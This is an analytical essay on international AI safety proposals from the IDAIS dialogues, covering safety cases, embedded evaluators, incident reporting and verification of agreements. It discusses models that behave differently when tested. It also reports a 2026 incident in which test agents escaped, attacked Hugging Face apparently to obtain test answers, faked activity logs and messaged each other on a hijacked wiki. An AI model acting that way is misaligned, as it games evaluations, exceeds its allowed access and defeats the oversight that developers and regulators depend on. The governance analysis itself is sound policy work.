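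A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo lists this *evaluation awareness* as one reason that testing a finished model is insufficient. It undermines the calculation above, because 30,000 clean trials would then limit Heron's failure rate in tests but provide almost no evidence about its failure rate in real use. Evaluators can respond by disguising tests as ordinary work, examining the model's reasoning and internal activity, and watching what it does inside the company before release. Each method makes it harder for a model to pass by behaving well only during tests, but none rules it out.

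Cyberattacks are among the easier red lines to measure, since a break-in either succeeds or fails. Deception and power seeking are much harder, because a false answer may be a mistake and any useful assistant gains some influence over its users. One approach is to look for narrower signs. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for strategic deception, self-replication, cyberattacks and other risks. Concordia AI's list of these risks includes uncontrolled AI research and collusion between systems, but not power seeking in general. Leaving it out is probably sensible, but it means that one of the Beijing red lines has no direct test.

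The Shanghai framework is also the clearest case of an institution using the scientists' vocabulary. The laboratory employs two Venice signatories, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out the idea that safety should improve at the same rate as capabilities, takes its five red lines from IDAIS. But the yellow warning lines below the red ones did not come from the Venice statement, because the laboratory's director had proposed them in July 2024, two months earlier.

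### How the Shanghai statement changed the proposal

IDAIS met for the fourth time in Shanghai in July 2025 and focused on AI deception. According to IDAIS, the scientists again wanted states to require safety assurance from developers, including rigorous evaluations, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and monitoring before and after deployment. They also repeated their call for an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

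The tone was more urgent because earlier statements, as Concordia AI points out, had treated the risks as mostly in the future, whereas this one described systems that already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Evaluation awareness is therefore more than a theoretical objection to the Venice framework. It may also explain the call for "safe-by-design" systems, which developers would build to be safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later. A safety case for such a system would depend less on tests that the system might recognize as tests.

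The other addition was "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take. A red line about behaviour fits Heron's safety case better than most of the Beijing lines, because the developer can argue that safeguards will prevent an attack and doesn't have to show that the model is incapable of one. As with the Beijing line on power seeking, a violation might be discovered too late, so early-warning thresholds based on capability are still necessary.

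Neither kind of red line on *autonomous* attacks covers a model that helps a human criminal. The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in 2026, addressed this more directly. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted stronger safeguards on frontier models and better capacity to evaluate them.

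### How much of the framework existed by December 2026

Companies have adopted early-warning thresholds more widely than any other part of the framework, and the Venice signatories acknowledged that they were building on existing company policies. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frontier safety frameworks, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These describe how a company plans to test and control its most capable models, and mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. But many of the measures are voluntary, and companies have a mixed record on voluntary promises. A study cited in the report found that they did worst on protecting model weights, and Heron's safety case depends on that protection. The record was worse in China, where none of the companies that signed the Seoul safety commitments had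 fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025).

Anthropic's risk reports, which the non-profit evaluator METR has reviewed, may be the closest thing to a published safety case. For its review of a pilot report in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a report from February 2026, also drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. This comes fairly close to the audit that the Venice signatories had in mind, but Anthropic chose to write the reports and have METR review them, and no state authority had to approve anything.

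METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. That suits risks that arise inside companies, but it cannot block the release of a particular model. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

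The European Union has the laws closest to the Venice framework. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Bengio helped write the safety chapter. Companies that sign the code define levels of risk in advance, and before releasing a model they send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They normally have to use independent evaluators too. The code also includes a measure on monitoring models after release, which Casper and Mindermann cite. It contains most of the Venice elements in some form, but companies don't need the AI Office's approval before release, and their reports don't have to include the quantitative proof of safety that IDAIS wanted.

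California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is weaker. Large developers must publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which partly substitutes for the engineers' duty but doesn't oblige anyone to report. It doesn't require an independent audit or a safety case that the state could reject.

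Independent auditing advanced quickly in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

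OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower arrangements for Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the research group Transluce, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

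The Venice signatories wanted auditors to have enough access to "staff, systems and records" to verify a developer's claims. OpenAI's programme falls short of that standard. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level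 access.

Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This doesn't give it more access, but it lets outsiders judge how far to trust its conclusions. Funding is also a problem for all these evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses deploy AI, each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years. Public funding, or a levy that a regulator collected from all developers, would make it easier for evaluators to report unfavorable findings.

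The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, extends outside auditing to more companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Most of the leading American developers would then have outside audits, one element of the Venice framework, but without the legal mandate that the signatories wanted. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors first.

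## Agreements between states: emergency preparedness and verification

A developer submits its safety case to its own government. A serious accident would also harm other countries, but they might never see the evidence or hear that anything had gone wrong. The Venice signatories therefore want national AI safety authorities to make four commitments to each other, covering model registration and disclosure, incident reporting, tripwires, and contingency plans.

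### What the authorities would commit to

IDAIS does little more than name these measures, so I will use the invented model Heron again as an example. *Registration* would put Heron on an official list, ideally before training began, with its developer, data centre location and computing power. *Disclosure* would add details such as test results and safeguards. If Heron got out of its test environment, an *incident report* would record what happened, when, what damage it did and how the developer responded.

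A *tripwire* is a condition that triggers a response agreed in advance. For example, governments could agree that if a model gains unauthorised access to the internet, its developer must stop running it and the national authority must alert the others within a day. They need to settle this beforehand because a government that has just learned that its leading AI company is in trouble will find reasons to make an exception. A *contingency plan* sets out who calls whom after a tripwire is triggered, who can order a cloud provider to shut down Heron's servers, and who warns potential victims.

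Much of this came from the two earlier IDAIS meetings.

| | Ditchley, 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Creation, sale or use of models above a capability threshold | Models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold | Models, with no threshold given |
| Incidents | Governments track them | Not mentioned | Reporting, with central databases as an option |
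| Response to danger | Immediate shutdown if a system crosses a red line | Government "levers" to stop dangerous models | Tripwires and contingency plans |
| Market access | Not mentioned | Depends on an international audit of a country's rules | One possible penalty for breaking global standards |

The Ditchley statement, published by CHAI, was in some ways the toughest of the three. It also asked governments to monitor large data centres and to register open-source copies of powerful models. The Venice statement includes neither demand. Dropping the second was realistic, because nobody could list every copy of a file that anyone can download.

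### An international body and its main sanction

The international body would start mostly as a forum where national authorities compare regulations and make sure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures. Later it could set standards and use verification to enforce each country's safety assurance framework. The two published texts differ slightly on auditing national regulations, which is an "eventual" task only in the version that Gardels published.

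The main penalty available is loss of market access. Its effectiveness depends on how much the market is worth. If following global standards costs a developer $2 billion a year, it will comply to keep $5 billion of annual profit in the participating countries, but not to keep $1 billion. Excluding a developer also hurts those countries, since they may lose the best available models.

The European Union has had a similar power since 2 August 2026, when its AI Office became able to demand access to models and restrict them from the market (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*). But the EU would punish the company at fault, whereas the audit that IDAIS proposed in Beijing would judge a whole country's regulations. A careful developer could then lose its foreign customers because its government's rules were too weak. That seems unfair, though it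 would give the developer a strong reason to lobby for better rules.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. The damage was limited, but few real events have come closer to the emergencies the Venice signatories had in mind.

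Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, states that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day but did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. European Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed them privately before that, as had Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests (Reuters report in ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

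OpenAI probably did not have to tell any AI regulator about the incident. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since set a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, but Mission Local reported that a state official told lawmakers the incident "did not meet the threshold".

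*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident in the same way. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to use deception against its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator would often need the report to find out whether an incident met these conditions.

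European law is less clear. The duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable anyway but that future ones may not be. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. By December it was preparing formal investigations, according to Bloomberg's sources, although the AI Act exempts research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

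There was no international contingency plan to activate. Of the Venice measures, registration would probably have helped, provided that it covered unreleased models. An authority that heard from Hugging Face on 16 July could have asked every registered developer to check its own agents. But the gain might have been small, because OpenAI was already in touch with Hugging Face that day and still needed four days to make the connection.

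An earlier report could have made more difference. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. If unauthorised internet access had been a tripwire, and OpenAI had recognised that its agents had crossed it, testing would have had to stop before the attack. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and written about 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and no existing monitoring had caught it, according to The Next Web. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so the authorities would also need to take reports from victims and independent researchers.

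They would then have to inform each other. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share confidential reports with other countries under suitable agreements, but that some American state laws restrict sharing. The first responses to the attack were domestic. OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Lawmakers from three states asked companies for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

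### Why a promise needs checking

OpenAI had reasons to be open with regulators, but a government that has promised a rival not to train a model above some size might have much stronger reasons to lie. Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if it is caught. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, which is negative once *p* is above 0.2. But if a secret model might bring a decisive military advantage worth 1,000, *p* has to be above 0.96. So moderately good verification might be enough for an agreement to share incident reports, but not for a limit on the most powerful systems.

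The signatories name three routes to verification: independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms on AI chips.

An independent auditor could check that a safeguard described in Heron's safety case is switched on. The auditor would have to see how the safeguard works without revealing its weaknesses or Heron's weights to anyone else. The developer could cheat by showing the auditor one version of Heron and using another. Random visits and access to internal records make this harder, but the developer could still run the other version in a data centre the auditor doesn't know about.

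A software audit trail is a log of what happened during training or use. It could support the claim that Heron was trained only on declared data. The developer would publish a digital fingerprint of each part of the log. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if someone later changed that part. Inspectors could then rerun random parts of the training, using a sealed computer to protect the code and data. If 1% of the parts were false, checking 300 would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

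However, a perfect log of one training run provides no evidence about unlogged runs. An AI system might also tamper with the log. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their activity records, according to the investigation that Mission Local describes.

Mechanisms on chips could check the size of a training run. Suppose a state declares that it has trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 60 days they could perform:

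100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

Secure counters on the chips could report the total computation used without revealing the model or its data. If the total came to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would want an explanation. The state could say that half the chips were serving customers, so the mechanism would also need to distinguish training from ordinary use. A state could also cheat by using undeclared chips, tampering with the counters, or disguising one large run as several small ones.

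Both sides also have to accept the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip sold in China. China would be just as suspicious of a counter that Americans designed, which is a good reason for international teams to develop these methods and try to break them together, as the signatories propose.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested. *Verification for International AI Governance*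 (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is somewhat more optimistic and finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances. The two conclusions are compatible, since inspectors and simple monitoring devices may be enough for a modest agreement. Neither paper supports the idea that governments can already rely on chips to enforce a strict limit on training.

### The arms-control precedent

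The signatories argue that trusted verification methods have allowed states to make agreements despite geopolitical tensions, and could do so again. Verification did make some arms-control treaties possible. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched missiles being destroyed.

Gardels's own list of treaties that Pugwash influenced is less encouraging. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, in part because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of verification, and the Soviet Union deceived the other parties by running a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

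AI is harder to verify than missiles. Someone can copy a trained model in minutes, while a missile has to be built in a factory. The same data centre can train a dangerous model, translate documents and design drugs, so inspectors can't treat its existence as a violation. Private companies own most of the relevant equipment and have commercial secrets to protect. Chips are the part of AI most like missiles, because they are physical objects from a small number of manufacturers and need a lot of electricity when thousands of them run together. Missile agreements are therefore a better precedent for an agreement about large training runs than for one about what people do with finished models.

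### Who would pay for the research

At Ditchley, their first meeting, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety work in at least the same proportion. In Beijing they asked both developers and governments for at least a third. The Venice signatories instead proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would support independent research with money from governments, philanthropists and companies. The funds would eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending in Gardels's text, but "a significant fraction" in the IDAIS text.

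Even with the firmer wording, the Venice target may be lower than the earlier ones. Under the Ditchley proposal, a developer with a $9 billion research budget would have spent $3 billion of it on safety. If the Venice funds added $3 billion to that budget, safety would receive a quarter of the total rather than a third. But independent researchers would control the Venice money, whereas the Ditchley proposal would have let developers decide what counted as safety research.

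Actual spending seems to be far below any of these targets. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend at least $1 billion each on evaluation over five years, which is large by the standards of the field. Yet OpenAI spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to figures obtained by The Information. A third of that is $2.2 billion, more than the $2 billion minimum for the entire five-year plan. Safety researchers could hardly have absorbed such a sum at once, and the signatories wanted the funds to grow over time. But "a significant fraction" is so vague that a government could claim almost any amount meets it.

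### Which governments might take part

By December 2026 many countries had an AI safety institute. Most of them test models and do research, and they have little of the power that the Venice proposal requires to detect and respond to incidents. Their international network is the closest match to the proposed forum, but China was not a member when the network began in 2024.

China set up its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and does not itself test models. Three of its leading figures, Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, signed the Venice statement. This makes CnAISDA a natural partner for talks, but its relationship with the government is unclear,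 and it would need new powers to act as China's emergency authority.

Support has grown much faster among people inside AI companies, only two of whom signed in Venice. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. This is close to the Venice call for verification research, but the employees want the option of slowing the whole frontier, while the Venice signatories mostly wanted to prepare for emergencies.

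Britain is making the most relevant attempt at an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU. But Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The Venice signatories wanted national authorities first, which seems better for emergencies, because a promise to disclose incidents achieves little if no national authority can make companies reveal them.

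Governments have good reasons to hesitate. An international audit of national rules would limit their sovereignty, especially if a bad result closed foreign markets to their companies. The signatories can reply that national authorities would still write and enforce the rules and that the common minimum would be small. This answers the objection well for incident reporting, but less well for the later stage, when the body would help enforce standards. Espionage is an equally serious concern, since an incident report can reveal how a company's defences failed, and an inspector may be a spy. Methods that protect secrets should eventually help. Until they exist, authorities could share brief warnings and keep the technical details within their own countries.

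A scheme without the United States or China would miss much of the world's frontier AI, but a group of countries with a large enough market could still ask American and Chinese companies for incident reports without waiting for either government to sign. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in 2026, but OpenAI filed an incident report in Brussels about the German wiki because it wants to do business in Europe. These countries would have far less influence over models that the American and Chinese governments build for themselves.
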